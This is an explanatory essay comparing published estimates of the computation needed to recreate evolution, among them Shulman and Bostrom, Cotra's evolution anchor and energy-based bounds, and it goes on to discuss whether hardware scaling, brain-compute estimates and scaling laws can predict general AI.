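Evolution is the only process known to have produced general intelligence from scratch, so several writers have estimated how much computation it would take to repeat it. Their estimates range from about 10⁴⁰ to 10⁶⁰ operations, mostly because some writers count the activity of neurons, while others count the copying of DNA or the behaviour of every atom.

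FLOP/s, or FLOP per second, measures a computer's speed. A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so a machine that runs at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for a year performs about 3 × 10²³ FLOP.

### Every neuron for a billion years

Shulman and Bostrom counted neurons, because testing a candidate's intelligence probably means simulating its brain. They started with insects, of which about 10¹⁹ are alive at any time. A fruit fly has about 10⁵ neurons, and if every insect had that many, there would be 10²⁴ insect neurons. This is deliberately high, since most small insects have only a few thousand. They allowed ten times as many for all animals together, or 10²⁵. Humans hardly affect the total, because before farming there were fewer than 10⁷ people with under 10¹¹ neurons each, which is less than one ten-millionth of it.

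Nervous systems are less than a billion years old. Shulman and Bostrom rounded this up to a billion and assumed that a computer had one year to simulate their evolution, so the simulation would have to run a billion times faster than evolution did.

The last factor is the cost of simulating one neuron, which depends on how much detail the simulation includes.

| Model of a neuron | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s needed to finish in a year | Total FLOP |
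|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract model of whole groups of neurons | 1 to 10 | 10³⁴ to 10³⁵ | 3 × 10⁴¹ to 3 × 10⁴² |
| Very simple single neuron | 1,000 | 10³⁷ | 3 × 10⁴⁴ |
| Electrically realistic neuron (Hodgkin–Huxley model) | 1.2 million | 10⁴⁰ | 4 × 10⁴⁷ |
| Neuron divided into many compartments | 1.2 to 12 billion | 10⁴³ to 10⁴⁴ | 4 × 10⁵⁰ to 4 × 10⁵¹ |

The third column multiplies the three factors:

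10²⁵ neurons × cost per neuron × 10⁹ = 10³⁴ to 10⁴⁴ FLOP/s

Shulman and Bostrom estimated the computing power needed to repeat evolution at 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ operations per second. The upper figure follows from their inputs, but the lower one is a thousand times too low. To get 10³¹, simulating each neuron would have to take only one operation every 17 minutes. Yampolskiy later quoted the calculation in full without correcting it.

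The slip doesn't damage their argument. When they wrote, the fastest supercomputer, Japan's K computer, ran at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, and ordinary computers were becoming ten times as powerful about every 6.7 years. At that rate, computing power grows by a factor of about 10¹⁵ in a century, just about enough to reach 10³¹ FLOP/s. Their claim that a century of Moore's law would not close the gap is therefore borderline for the printed figure of 10³¹ and clearly true for 10³⁴, which would take about 120 years.

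### Cotra's evolution anchor

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, wrote a report forecasting the arrival of transformative AI, meaning software that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She estimated the computation needed to train such a system by comparing it with six biological quantities, or "anchors". According to a summary by the research organisation Epoch AI, one anchor is the computation a human brain performs as it matures, and another is all the computation performed over evolution since the first neurons.

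The passage on evolution appears at length in a critique by Sempere (2022), *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*. Cotra put the first neurons about 600 million years ago, or roughly 10¹⁶ seconds. She took the nematode, a tiny worm, as the typical ancestor, with 10²¹ individuals alive at any time and 10⁴ FLOP/s for each one's brain:

10¹⁶ seconds × 10²¹ animals × 10⁴ FLOP/s = 10⁴¹ FLOP

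Using a worm to represent all animals is less odd than it seems. Seven billion people at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each total 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s, slightly less than the worms' 10²⁵, and people did not exist for most of the period.

Cotra's total is close to the low end of Shulman and Bostrom's corrected range, partly by coincidence. A nematode such as *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons, so her worms together have some 30 times fewer neurons than Shulman and Bostrom's insects, but she assumed about 30 times as much computation per neuron as their least demanding model does. Applying her per-neuron figure to their insects would give about 3 × 10⁴² FLOP.

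She gave this anchor only 10% weight in her forecast. It represents the hypothesis that human-designed architectures and training methods are about as efficient as natural selection. She expected better algorithms to reduce the requirement from 10⁴¹ FLOP in 2020 to about 10³⁶ by 2100.

### Counting DNA instead

Yampolskiy, who thought that a lack of computing power was the most likely reason nobody evolves software, collected estimates that treat all living things as one computer. The smallest estimate counts only the generations since life began, about 10¹², and a phone performs more steps than that in an hour. But each generation can include 10³⁰ organisms, all of them subject to natural selection.

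By another estimate, the world's cells contain 5.3 × 10³⁷ base pairs of DNA. If cells read all of it at 30 bases per second, they would perform about 1.6 × 10³⁹ operations per second. This is an upper bound, because cells read only part of their DNA at any time.

The computer scientist Matt Mahoney, whom Yampolskiy quotes, counted copying. He assumed 10³¹ cells with 10⁶ base pairs each, which divide about every 10⁶ seconds. Three billion years is about 10¹⁷ seconds, enough for 10¹¹ divisions:

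10³¹ × 10⁶ × 10¹¹ = 10⁴⁸ copying operations

Including the production of RNA and proteins raises this to about 10⁵⁰. Mahoney put the world's computing power at 10²⁰ operations per second and assumed it would grow tenfold every five years, in which case "something this powerful" would exist by about 2080. The world's computers would then perform about 10³³ operations per second, matching his estimate for the living world, so they would still need three billion years to repeat its history. Computing power would have to grow for nearly another half-century before they could do it in one year.

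Copying a base is not equivalent to a FLOP, and most of this copying took place in bacteria. Neuron counts are preferable mainly because an engineer whose computer runs on electricity does not have to evolve a metabolism. But these counts may leave out something useful. Shulman and Bostrom cite Eric Baum's argument that the organisation of the genome, which is older than neurons, is itself a valuable representation for evolution to work on. Engineers who start with neurons have to supply their own encoding.

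### Starting the simulation later

Hannun treated the starting point as a choice with costs on both sides. A simple organism is easy to program, but intelligence takes longer to evolve from it. A complex one saves time, but the engineer has to decide which of its features matter, and a wrong decision may rule out intelligence altogether. He proposed choosing the starting point S that minimises:

C(S) + T(S)

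Here C is the complexity of the most advanced organism at a given stage, and T is the time from that stage to human intelligence. In Hannun's plot of complexity against time, the curve stays low for about 3.5 billion years after the Earth formed, then rises steeply from around the time the first large multicellular organisms appeared. He therefore suggested starting with a digital counterpart of simple multicellular life. The first individuals would already have a genome, an encoding and a way to reproduce, all of which could keep evolving.

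This start would also skip the merger of two simple cells that produced the complex cells of animals and plants. That merger may have been a fluke, but multicellular life probably was not, since it evolved independently at least 25 times.

The formula can't determine the best starting point, because complexity and time have no common unit and Hannun drew the complexity curve from his own judgment. His proposal also doesn't reduce the neuron counts, because they already begin at about the stage he proposes.

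Repeating evolution would take much less computation if engineers started with a system as capable as the last common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees. Simulating ten million individuals for six million years, at Cotra's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for each brain, would take about 2 × 10³⁶ FLOP, some 50,000 times less than her anchor. But engineers would first have to build the equivalent of an ape by some other method.

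### What would lower the figure

Shulman and Bostrom pointed out that natural selection was a wasteful way to produce intelligence. Contests between parasites and immune systems drove much of the selection. Evolution also keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal, because it doesn't exploit the tendency of similar mutations to have similar effects. An engineer could avoid this waste and select for intelligence directly.

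Shorter tests could reduce the computation even further. The neuron counts include every second of every animal's life. An insect that lives for a month uses its brain for about 2.6 million seconds, so a test lasting 26 seconds would take 100,000 times less computation. Abstract environments, such as simple games or mathematical puzzles, make short tests possible, though a short test may pick the wrong candidates.

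Shulman and Bostrom thought that improvements like these could plausibly remove many orders of magnitude of computation, but they could not say whether the saving would be 5, 10 or 25. One reason is that separate savings multiply. Five improvements would together save 5 orders of magnitude if each cut the computation tenfold, 10 if each cut it a hundredfold, and 25 if each cut it 100,000-fold. Some savings also overlap. For example, a candidate that lives for 26 seconds in a puzzle already has no parasites to fight, so leaving out parasites saves nothing more. Nobody can measure the total saving until an artificial run has produced general intelligence, because only then could the computation it used be compared with nature's.

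Evolutionary engineers have not found savings of 25 orders of magnitude, which is limited evidence that none exist. Such savings would reduce 3 × 10⁴¹ FLOP to 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, which a computer running at 10¹² FLOP/s performs in about eight hours. The 2017 search that evolved image classifiers used 3,000 times as much computation in each run and produced only image classifiers.

### What would raise it

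The neuron counts leave out the animals' surroundings. Sempere objected that what a neuron does depends on what the animal senses, so the computer has to simulate those surroundings too. Training AlphaGo, for example, required keeping track of the board.

The computation needed to simulate the environment depends on how detailed the world is and how many animals share it. Sempere estimated that the video game Minecraft needs about 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s. Ahuja and Schmidt (2023), in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, calculated that running the game for a billion years would take about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. A supercomputer that simulates the Earth's atmosphere would use about 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP in the same time. Both are negligible beside the 10⁴¹ FLOP needed for the brains. But if each of Cotra's worms needed its own game, the worlds would take 50 million times as much computation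 as the brains, and the total would be 5 × 10⁴⁸ FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt spent about twenty hours trying to improve on Sempere's figures and gave up, partly because they would have had to guess what kind of world is sufficient.

At the other extreme, a blogger known as Meandering Moose estimated the computation needed to simulate every atom. The estimate assumed one FLOP per second for each of the 10²⁸ atoms in each of 10¹⁰ people, multiplied by a million to include other life and the environment. Simulating 10¹⁶ seconds would then take 10⁶⁰ FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt thought one FLOP per second per atom was far too low and the factor of a million arbitrary. Simulating every atom would be necessary only if intelligence could not evolve in a simpler world, which Shulman and Bostrom considered unlikely. Robots could evolve in the real world instead of a simulated one, but this might take millions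 of years.

Ege Erdil based an estimate on energy instead of simulation. The Earth's energy budget is about 4 × 10²⁴ joules a year, and the Landauer limit is the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. In the most favourable conditions, the budget would be enough for about 10⁴⁷ erasures a year. Erdil reduced this by about eleven orders of magnitude because real systems use far more energy than the limit, the Earth is warm, which raises the limit, one FLOP takes many erasures, and most of the energy does not go into evolution. This leaves about 10⁴⁵ FLOP over a billion years.

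Ahuja and Schmidt replaced the theoretical limit with the efficiency of a human brain or a whole human body, which gave 6 × 10⁴⁰ and 2 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP respectively. They proposed the lower figure as an upper bound. They acknowledged that simulating a process can take more energy than the process itself, so the figure limits only what nature could have computed, not what a computer would need.

The final upward correction is for luck that the observation selection effect may hide. Erdil put this correction at no more than six orders of magnitude. He used a model by Hanson in which one planet in 10²⁰ produces a civilisation that expands into space, after between three and twelve hard steps. Engineers would not have to simulate 10²⁰ planets, because with n hard steps the chance of success grows as the nth power of time. They could run one simulation longer, by a factor of roughly:

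(10²⁰)^(1/n)

The run would have to be about 2,000 times as long if there were six hard steps, and 5 million times as long if there were three. Erdil also argued that no correction is needed if the abilities that matter all evolved in the past ten million years, because hard steps should be hundreds of millions of years apart. But the multipliers depend on Hanson's figure for how rare civilisations are. If only one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ produced a civilisation, six hard steps would require a run 10¹⁶⁷ times as long.

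### The gap to today's training runs

According to Epoch AI's published estimates, the largest known training run up to September 2025 used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Developers rarely disclose such figures, and later runs may have been larger. Cotra's anchor is 2 × 10¹⁴ times as large. If the largest runs grew fivefold every year, closing that gap would take:

log(2 × 10¹⁴) / log 5 ≈ 20 years

| Estimate | Total operations | Multiple of the largest known run | Years at fivefold growth |
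|---|---|---|---|
| Ahuja and Schmidt, from energy | 2 × 10⁴⁰ | 4 × 10¹³ | 19 |
| Cotra | 10⁴¹ | 2 × 10¹⁴ | 20 |
| Shulman and Bostrom, corrected low end | 3 × 10⁴¹ | 6 × 10¹⁴ | 21 |
| Erdil, from energy | 10⁴⁵ | 2 × 10¹⁸ | 26 |
| Mahoney, from DNA, RNA and proteins | 10⁵⁰ | 2 × 10²³ | 33 |
| Shulman and Bostrom, high end | 4 × 10⁵¹ | 8 × 10²⁴ | 36 |
| Meandering Moose, from atoms | 10⁶⁰ | 2 × 10³³ | 48 |

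With fivefold annual growth, each order of magnitude takes about 17 months, so the date depends more on the growth rate than on the estimate. At the 6.7 years per order of magnitude that Shulman and Bostrom used, reaching Cotra's figure would take 96 years. If engineers could cut the required computation by ten orders of magnitude, fivefold annual growth would close the remaining gap in about six years. All these dates assume that the growth continues, which is a strong assumption for a 200-trillion-fold increase.

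### Do such figures predict anything?

The gap can be used to predict when machine intelligence will arrive only if engineers build it by repeating evolution or by a method that needs as much computation. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, argued that biological quantities are of very little use for predicting this date, because engineers will not build machine intelligence the way biology built intelligence. His essay is an imaginary dialogue that begins with Moravec's 1988 forecast of human-level machines by about 2010.

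Yudkowsky thought that progress comes from new kinds of algorithm, each of which changes how much computation a task requires. Ahuja and Schmidt compare the approach he criticized to expecting ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, to match GPT-3 with enough computing power. Yudkowsky also thought Cotra's dates were too late, since researchers would probably find a better method before the existing one became affordable.

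The usual reply is that the evolution anchor is a soft upper bound. Engineers should not need more computation than blind natural selection did, and they may need far less. Sempere found the anchor persuasive for this reason, though he objected to the number.

This defence is reasonable if the estimate includes everything evolution used, Earth was not exceptionally lucky, and engineers know how to use the computation. The last condition matters because, with a score that gives no partial credit, 10⁴¹ guesses are enough to try every string of 136 binary digits but not every string of 137. An engineer without a suitable encoding and environment could therefore use 10⁴¹ FLOP and get nothing.

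Earlier forecasters relied on the computation of a single human brain, which has already failed as an upper bound. At Cotra's rate, a brain performs about 10²⁴ FLOP in thirty years, and the largest known training run used 500 times as much without producing general machine intelligence. Yudkowsky made a similar point, noting that Cotra's proposal would require about ten trillion times as much computation as the single-brain figure.

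Responding to a different part of Yudkowsky's argument, Carl Shulman held that better algorithms mostly follow from more computing power, because researchers quickly find the best methods for the machines they have. If so, a forecast based on computation can be useful without specifying the algorithm.

Later evidence supports parts of both views. Cotra gave transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, a review of her report and Yudkowsky's critique. In 2026, the blog's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* judged that she had been right to expect smooth progress from more computation, but that her dates now looked about twenty years too late. It also judged that Yudkowsky had been right to call the dates too late, although the new paradigm he expected had not appeared.

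Cotra's main error was underestimating algorithmic progress. She had expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, but later data suggested 200%. Combined with computing power growing 3.6 times a year, this made effective computation grow 10.7 times a year, compared with the 3.6 times she had forecast. Putting the newer figures into an updated version of her model moved the date to about 2030.

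The retrospective puts the evolution anchor at 10⁴⁵ FLOP, ten thousand times Cotra's figure, but notes that removing the highest and lowest anchors barely changes the forecast because they roughly cancel. Marius Hobbhahn had already proposed cutting the evolution anchor's weight to 3% because evolutionary algorithms are inefficient. A comment on *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors* suggested that Cotra could instead have divided the anchor by how much more efficient human-directed training is than evolution.

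Either change would make machine intelligence appear to need less computing power without reducing the amount needed to evolve it. The rapid progress in algorithms was mostly in training neural networks by gradient descent, so an attempt to repeat evolution can rely only on growth in raw computing power. If that grows by a factor of 3.6 a year, it would take about 26 years to reach 10⁴¹ FLOP.

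## Can hardware growth deliver general intelligence?

De Garis expected Moore's law to make artificial brains practical, and repeating evolution would become feasible only after decades of further growth in computing power. Both depend on hardware scaling, which is growth in available computation through faster, cheaper or more numerous chips. People who invoke hardware scaling may be claiming that enough hardware is necessary for general intelligence, that it is sufficient, or that we can use hardware growth to predict when general intelligence will arrive.

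In 1976 Moravec argued that hardware growth was necessary for general intelligence. He complained that ideas about artificial intelligence left out an "essential ingredient", because computers were then a million times less powerful than intelligent nervous systems. His adviser John McCarthy, a founder of the field, disagreed. According to Moravec's *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), McCarthy thought that existing computers were fast enough and that the field was waiting for theoretical breakthroughs, which he jokingly put at two Newtons and three Einsteins.

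Hardly anyone has argued outright that hardware growth alone would be enough. Moravec came close when he wrote that "with enough power anything will fly", meaning that crude programs would work on a fast enough machine and could then help to build better ones. The inventor Ray Kurzweil was confident about the hardware, but in Edge's *THE SINGULARITY* he said it was "more controversial" whether the software would exist.

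The claim about dates is the most influential. Moravec wrote in *Power and Presence* (1998) that the arrival of intelligent machines "is paced by the growth of computing power", and Cotra's forecast makes a similar assumption. The claim could be true even if hardware is not sufficient, as long as everything else arrives soon after it. But if the algorithms take another century, the claim is false, even though the hardware is necessary.

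### Estimates of the brain's computing power

Moravec based his best-known estimate on the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second, and a robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection:

1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 10⁹ instructions per second

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10¹⁴ instructions per second for the whole brain. Moravec supported this figure with a comparison to computer chess. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, did the equivalent of 3 × 10¹² instructions per second, a thirtieth of the estimate. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. This is weak support, because nobody had measured that fraction, and a third or a hundredth would have sounded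 just as plausible.

Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, objected that the retina does much more than detect edges and movement. For example, it also anticipates motion and adapts to different lighting. Neural networks that predict the retina's output use at least ten thousand times as much computation as Moravec estimated, though they may use far more than they need.

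Carlsmith, who consulted more than 30 experts, relied mainly on counting the signals that pass between neurons:

10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses × 0.1 to 1 signals per second × 1 to 100 FLOP per signal = 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

Carlsmith thought that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would more likely than not be enough to match the brain, given the right software, and that there was less than a 10% chance of needing more than 10²¹. These figures estimate how much computing power would be enough, and the minimum may be lower. He compares this to counting the bricks in an old bridge, which shows how many are enough to cross the river, though a better design might need fewer.

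Other estimates are higher. Kurzweil used 10¹⁶ calculations per second in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to his 2005 book. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, put the brain at 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP/s.

| Estimate | Operations per second | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, early 1970s | 10¹² | Possible in about ten years, with an effort like the Apollo programme |
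| Moravec, mid-1980s | 10¹³ | In a $10,000 computer by 2020 or 2030 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10¹⁴ | In cheap machines in the 2020s |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10¹⁶ | For $1,000 around 2023 |
| Carlsmith, 2020 | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ | None |
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023 | 10²⁰ to 10²¹ | Less than a 1% chance of cheap, general machine labour by 2043 |

Moravec's estimate rose a hundredfold over 25 years, but his date for cheap machines hardly moved after the 1980s because computers were improving faster than he had expected.

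### What happened to the forecasts

Moravec's hardware forecast was good. Grace (2015) found that a billion FLOP/s cost about $3, fairly close to the $1 his graph implied for that year. Kurzweil's forecast was too optimistic. *Halfway to the Singularity* notes that, by Kurzweil's own data, $1,000 in 2023 bought about a hundredth of the computing power he had predicted. That is around 10¹⁴ calculations per second, the speed Moravec had expected cheap machines to reach in the 2020s.

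Kurzweil's main mistake was expecting growth in computer speed per dollar to accelerate. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he plotted the speed per dollar of 49 machines and found that the doubling time had fallen from three years in the early twentieth century to one year. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and another technology to take over, as transistors had replaced vacuum tubes. Conventional chips kept improving after 2019, but more slowly than he expected, and nothing has replaced them.

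Hardware growth has not produced general intelligence. In 2020 the Fugaku supercomputer already ran at 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, 400 times what Carlsmith thought was probably enough to match the human brain. Either his estimate is much too low, or a computer as powerful as the brain is not sufficient for general intelligence.

A machine learner has to be trained before it can do anything, and training means running it many times. AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing about five million games against itself. At eight one-hour games a day, a person would need about 1,700 years to play that many.

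Moravec anticipated this in 1998, when he suggested that factory supercomputers, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as a robot's own computer, would learn from large sets of examples and that manufacturers would copy the results into each robot. He underestimated the difference in computing power. If the largest known training run, of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, took 100 days, it needed about 600,000 times the computing power he expected in a cheap machine.

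Even so, the 2020s were a good guess for when machines would start to hold conversations and write useful programs, so Moravec's forecast supports a loose connection between hardware growth and when machines gain new abilities. Kurzweil's later forecast of a technological "singularity" in 2045 assumes much more. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, he reached this date by calculating when each year's new computers would have a billion times the capacity of all human brains. The comparison matters only if someone knows how to turn that capacity into intelligence.

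### The case for more computing power

Moravec argued that slow computers had caused failures that researchers blamed on their ideas. General computing power grew 100,000-fold between 1960 and 1990, but AI researchers had to use cheaper and cheaper machines, so their programs kept running at about a million instructions per second. After 1990 the speed available to them doubled every year, and programs began to recognise continuous speech and drive cars across the country.

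Methods changed as computers got faster. At 10 million instructions per second, programs for reading printed text used hand-built detectors for parts of letters. At 100 million, programs could learn unusual typefaces from examples. This history fits Moravec's account, but it does not show how much of the change was due to hardware, since by the 1990s researchers also had more data and decades of earlier ideas to draw on.

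Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that general methods that can use more computation eventually outperform programs built on researchers' own understanding of a subject. He drew his examples from chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In these fields, researchers' knowledge helped for a while but then became an obstacle, which is why Sutton called the lesson bitter. He considered search and learning the two methods able to use unlimited computation.

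Evolutionary engineers can cite Sutton's argument in their favor, since an evolutionary algorithm relies on search and needs little human knowledge of the solution. But his argument concerns which methods win as computation grows, and all of those methods needed a good algorithm. It does not imply that every general method will work if it runs for long enough.

### What ten times the computation buys

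The strongest evidence for scaling comes from formulas that relate a language model's prediction error to the resources used to train it, known as scaling laws. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They fitted this formula to the results:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

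L is the average error in predicting the next token, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens in the training text. The 1.69 is the error that would remain no matter how large the model is, because nobody can predict text perfectly. More parameters and more text can lower the other two terms, which make up the reducible loss.

Training takes about 6ND FLOP, so a developer with a fixed amount of computation C has to choose between a larger model and more text. With the best choice, both terms shrink at the same rate:

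reducible loss ∝ C^(−0.34 × 0.28 / (0.34 + 0.28)) ≈ C^(−0.154)

Since 10^(−0.154) is about 0.70, ten times as much computation cuts the reducible loss by about 30%. Each halving of that loss takes about 90 times as much computation.

Hoffmann's group used its results to train Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. For Chinchilla, the formula gives an error of 1.94, of which about 0.25 is reducible and the rest is error that nobody can remove. Ten times the computation would lower the error to about 1.86, cutting the reducible part by about 30% but the total by less than 4%.

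Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues later refitted the formula in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), and their exponents implied a cut of about 34% instead of 30%. The general relationship has held up well enough to make predictions. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had accurately forecast GPT-4's final error from training runs that used no more than a ten-thousandth of the computation. This is a much better record than that of the forecasts from brain size, although OpenAI predicted an error rate, not a date for general intelligence.

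### Fast computers with the wrong program

McCarthy objected that speed is useless without the right ideas. Moravec had claimed that brute-force solutions to most AI problems were already known. *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*, a reply filed under McCarthy's initials, called this "simply false" and proposed a test. By Moravec's figures, the laboratory's next computer could fully process a million-point picture in 32,000 seconds, or about nine hours. If speed was all that was missing, Moravec should have been able to demonstrate computer vision on one picture.

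This test is fair to someone who says he already has the program, but less fair to someone who needs the computer to find it. At nine hours per picture, learning to see from a million pictures would have taken a thousand years. Moravec had hoped that a growing computer would be "a platform to evolve the algorithms", but a machine that slow could not have served as one.

The reply to McCarthy is that computing power helps people discover algorithms, because they can try more of them. Carl Shulman made a similar argument about Cotra's forecast. The *Comments* conceded that the shortest path to artificial intelligence might well include the millionfold increase Moravec wanted. But more computing power helps only if people have a method of discovery that works.

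### Prediction and intelligence

Scaling laws describe a model's average error in predicting text, which may be low even when the model lacks an important ability. If only five words of a thousand-word proof require mathematical insight, a model that predicts the other 995 perfectly will have a very low average error even if it lacks that insight.

However, once a model has learned grammar and common phrases, more of its remaining reducible error comes from those five words. To reliably predict what follows "347 × 28 =", for example, a model needs some way to multiply. Better prediction therefore puts pressure on a model to acquire other abilities, though the formula does not show which ones or when.

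Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks that text is the wrong thing to learn from. In September 2026 Alliancy, a French technology magazine, reported in *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* that he considered LLMs "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He has often compared the amount of text in a model's training data with what a child sees. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and at roughly two megabytes per second through the optic nerves this comes to:

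16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 10¹⁴ bytes

That is as much data as the largest collections of training text contain, and it carries information about objects and movement that people rarely write down. The comparison doesn't show that intelligence requires visual data, and children born blind also learn to speak and reason.

LeCun's objection also applies to a particular kind of training, not to hardware in general. He wants systems that learn to predict what happens in the physical world, and training them on video would probably take a lot of computation too.

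### Data, electricity and chips

Hardware growth could stop before it produces general intelligence, or developers could run out of other training inputs, such as text. Chinchilla was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, a training run of C FLOP needs about √(20C/6) tokens, which is 41 trillion for the largest known run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and about 800 trillion for a run of 2 × 10²⁹. Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?* (2024) estimated the stock of public human text at around 300 trillion tokens, adjusted for quality and for the value of repeating good text, and projected that developers would use all of it between 2026 and 2032.

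Developers can respond by training on images and video, on text that models write, or on problems whose answers a computer can check. Training on checkable problems works well for mathematics and programming, but not for abilities that a computer can't score.

Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (2024) concluded that electricity and chip supplies would probably allow training runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030. That is 400 times the largest known run up to September 2025, an increase that would take less than four years at fivefold growth a year. The trend could therefore reach these limits before the end of the decade, more than ten years before it reached even the lowest estimates of the compute needed to repeat evolution.

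Cost may limit the growth of computation before physics does. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu (2022) found in *Trends in GPU Price-Performance* that the computation a dollar buys had doubled about every two and a half years, or grown by a factor of only 1.33 a year. If the computation in the largest runs grows fivefold a year, larger budgets and longer runs must supply the remaining factor of nearly four. If spending stopped growing, each tenfold increase in computation would take about eight years instead of 17 months.

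Allyn-Feuer and Sanders were more pessimistic about chips. They estimated that hardware in 2023 was about five orders of magnitude less cost-efficient than the brain, and that it would improve by no more than about two orders of magnitude in 15 years. This was one reason they gave machine labour only a 16% chance of costing less than $25 an hour by 2043, even if someone had already invented the algorithms. But the gap depends on their estimate that matching the brain takes 10²⁰ FLOP/s, and it disappears with Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵.

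Their final figure of 0.4% is the product of ten such probabilities, which also cover robots, wars and regulation. They acknowledged that such calculations are "almost fated to produce low odds", but defended theirs as fair. The figure also concerns cheap labour on a large scale. A single expensive machine that matched people at nearly all cognitive tasks would not meet that standard, though it would count as general machine intelligence.

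### Diminishing returns

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, emphasised in *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) how slowly error falls as computation rises. He used a 2020 scaling law with no irreducible error, in which error is inversely proportional to the twentieth root of computation. Under this law, halving the error takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much computation. In a 2026 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, he expected "appreciable slowing in 2027+".

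In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) cited studies of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration in which computation grew exponentially while performance improved only linearly. He also noted that the number of transistors on the best chips rose 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, yet few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

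Thorstad expects hardware growth to slow as well, because good ideas get harder to find. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteen-fold, and the industry kept up with Moore's law only by spending far more on research. Bottlenecks limit progress further. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but can't speed up the rest, the whole process becomes at most ten times as fast. De Garis's group hit such a bottleneck when evolution became faster but their simulated kitten was still slow.

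Thorstad argued against runaway growth in machine intelligence to far beyond the human level, and he granted for the sake of argument that machines might get close to human level. Diminishing returns are a serious problem for anyone who expects endless acceleration, but they matter less to an engineer who has to reach a fixed level, because steady linear progress will eventually get there if the hardware keeps growing.

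Small improvements can also have large effects on long tasks. If a system gets each step of a 50-step task right 95% of the time, it completes the whole task 8% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds 61% of the time. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, found in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) that the length of software tasks leading models could complete with a 50% success rate had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Thorstad had invited his opponents to supply a measure of performance that grows exponentially. Task length is a reasonable candidate, although it covers only certain kinds of work.

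The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in *On the Slow Death of Scaling* (2025) that size is a poor and unstable guide to performance, because small recent models outperform much larger ones from a year or two before. For example, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters did better than Falcon with 180 billion. The difference in computation was smaller than the difference in size, because Llama's developers trained it on 15 trillion tokens and Falcon's on 3.5 trillion. Llama had about a twenty-second as many parameters as Falcon but, by the 6ND rule, used about a fifth as much computation. Hooker's conclusion still holds in a weaker form, since the better model used less computation.

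### How much of the progress is due to hardware?

Epoch AI's data show the computation used in leading training runs growing about fivefold a year since 2020, while the models' abilities also grew rapidly. This appears to favour scaling but does not settle the matter, because better models do not always take more computation to train. Epoch AI estimated in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) that GPT-5, the better model, probably took less computation to train than GPT-4.5. OpenAI had found that additional reinforcement learning on a smaller model brought greater benefits than making the original training run larger. Epoch AI expected the drop in computation to be temporary, because developers would soon scale up reinforcement learning too.

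Algorithmic progress lets developers reach the same performance with less computation, but researchers disagree greatly about how much less. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the computation needed halves about every eight months, which makes algorithms nearly three times as efficient each year. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher looked at how quickly later models matched the scores of earlier ones with less computation.

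These estimates measure different things. A small new model can catch up with an older one partly by learning from the outputs of a larger model, so some of the apparent gain in efficiency comes from the computation used to train the larger model. Scher's measure also counts better data as better algorithms. Neither effect necessarily helps anyone build the first model to reach a new level of ability.

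Computation's share of progress depends heavily on the estimate of how fast algorithms improve. If algorithms improve threefold a year and computation grows fivefold, the combined growth is fifteenfold, and computation accounts for 59% of it on a logarithmic scale. If algorithms improve sixtyfold, computation accounts for only 28%. Cheaper chips alone, which increase computation 1.33-fold a year, account for 11% in the first case and 5% in the second.

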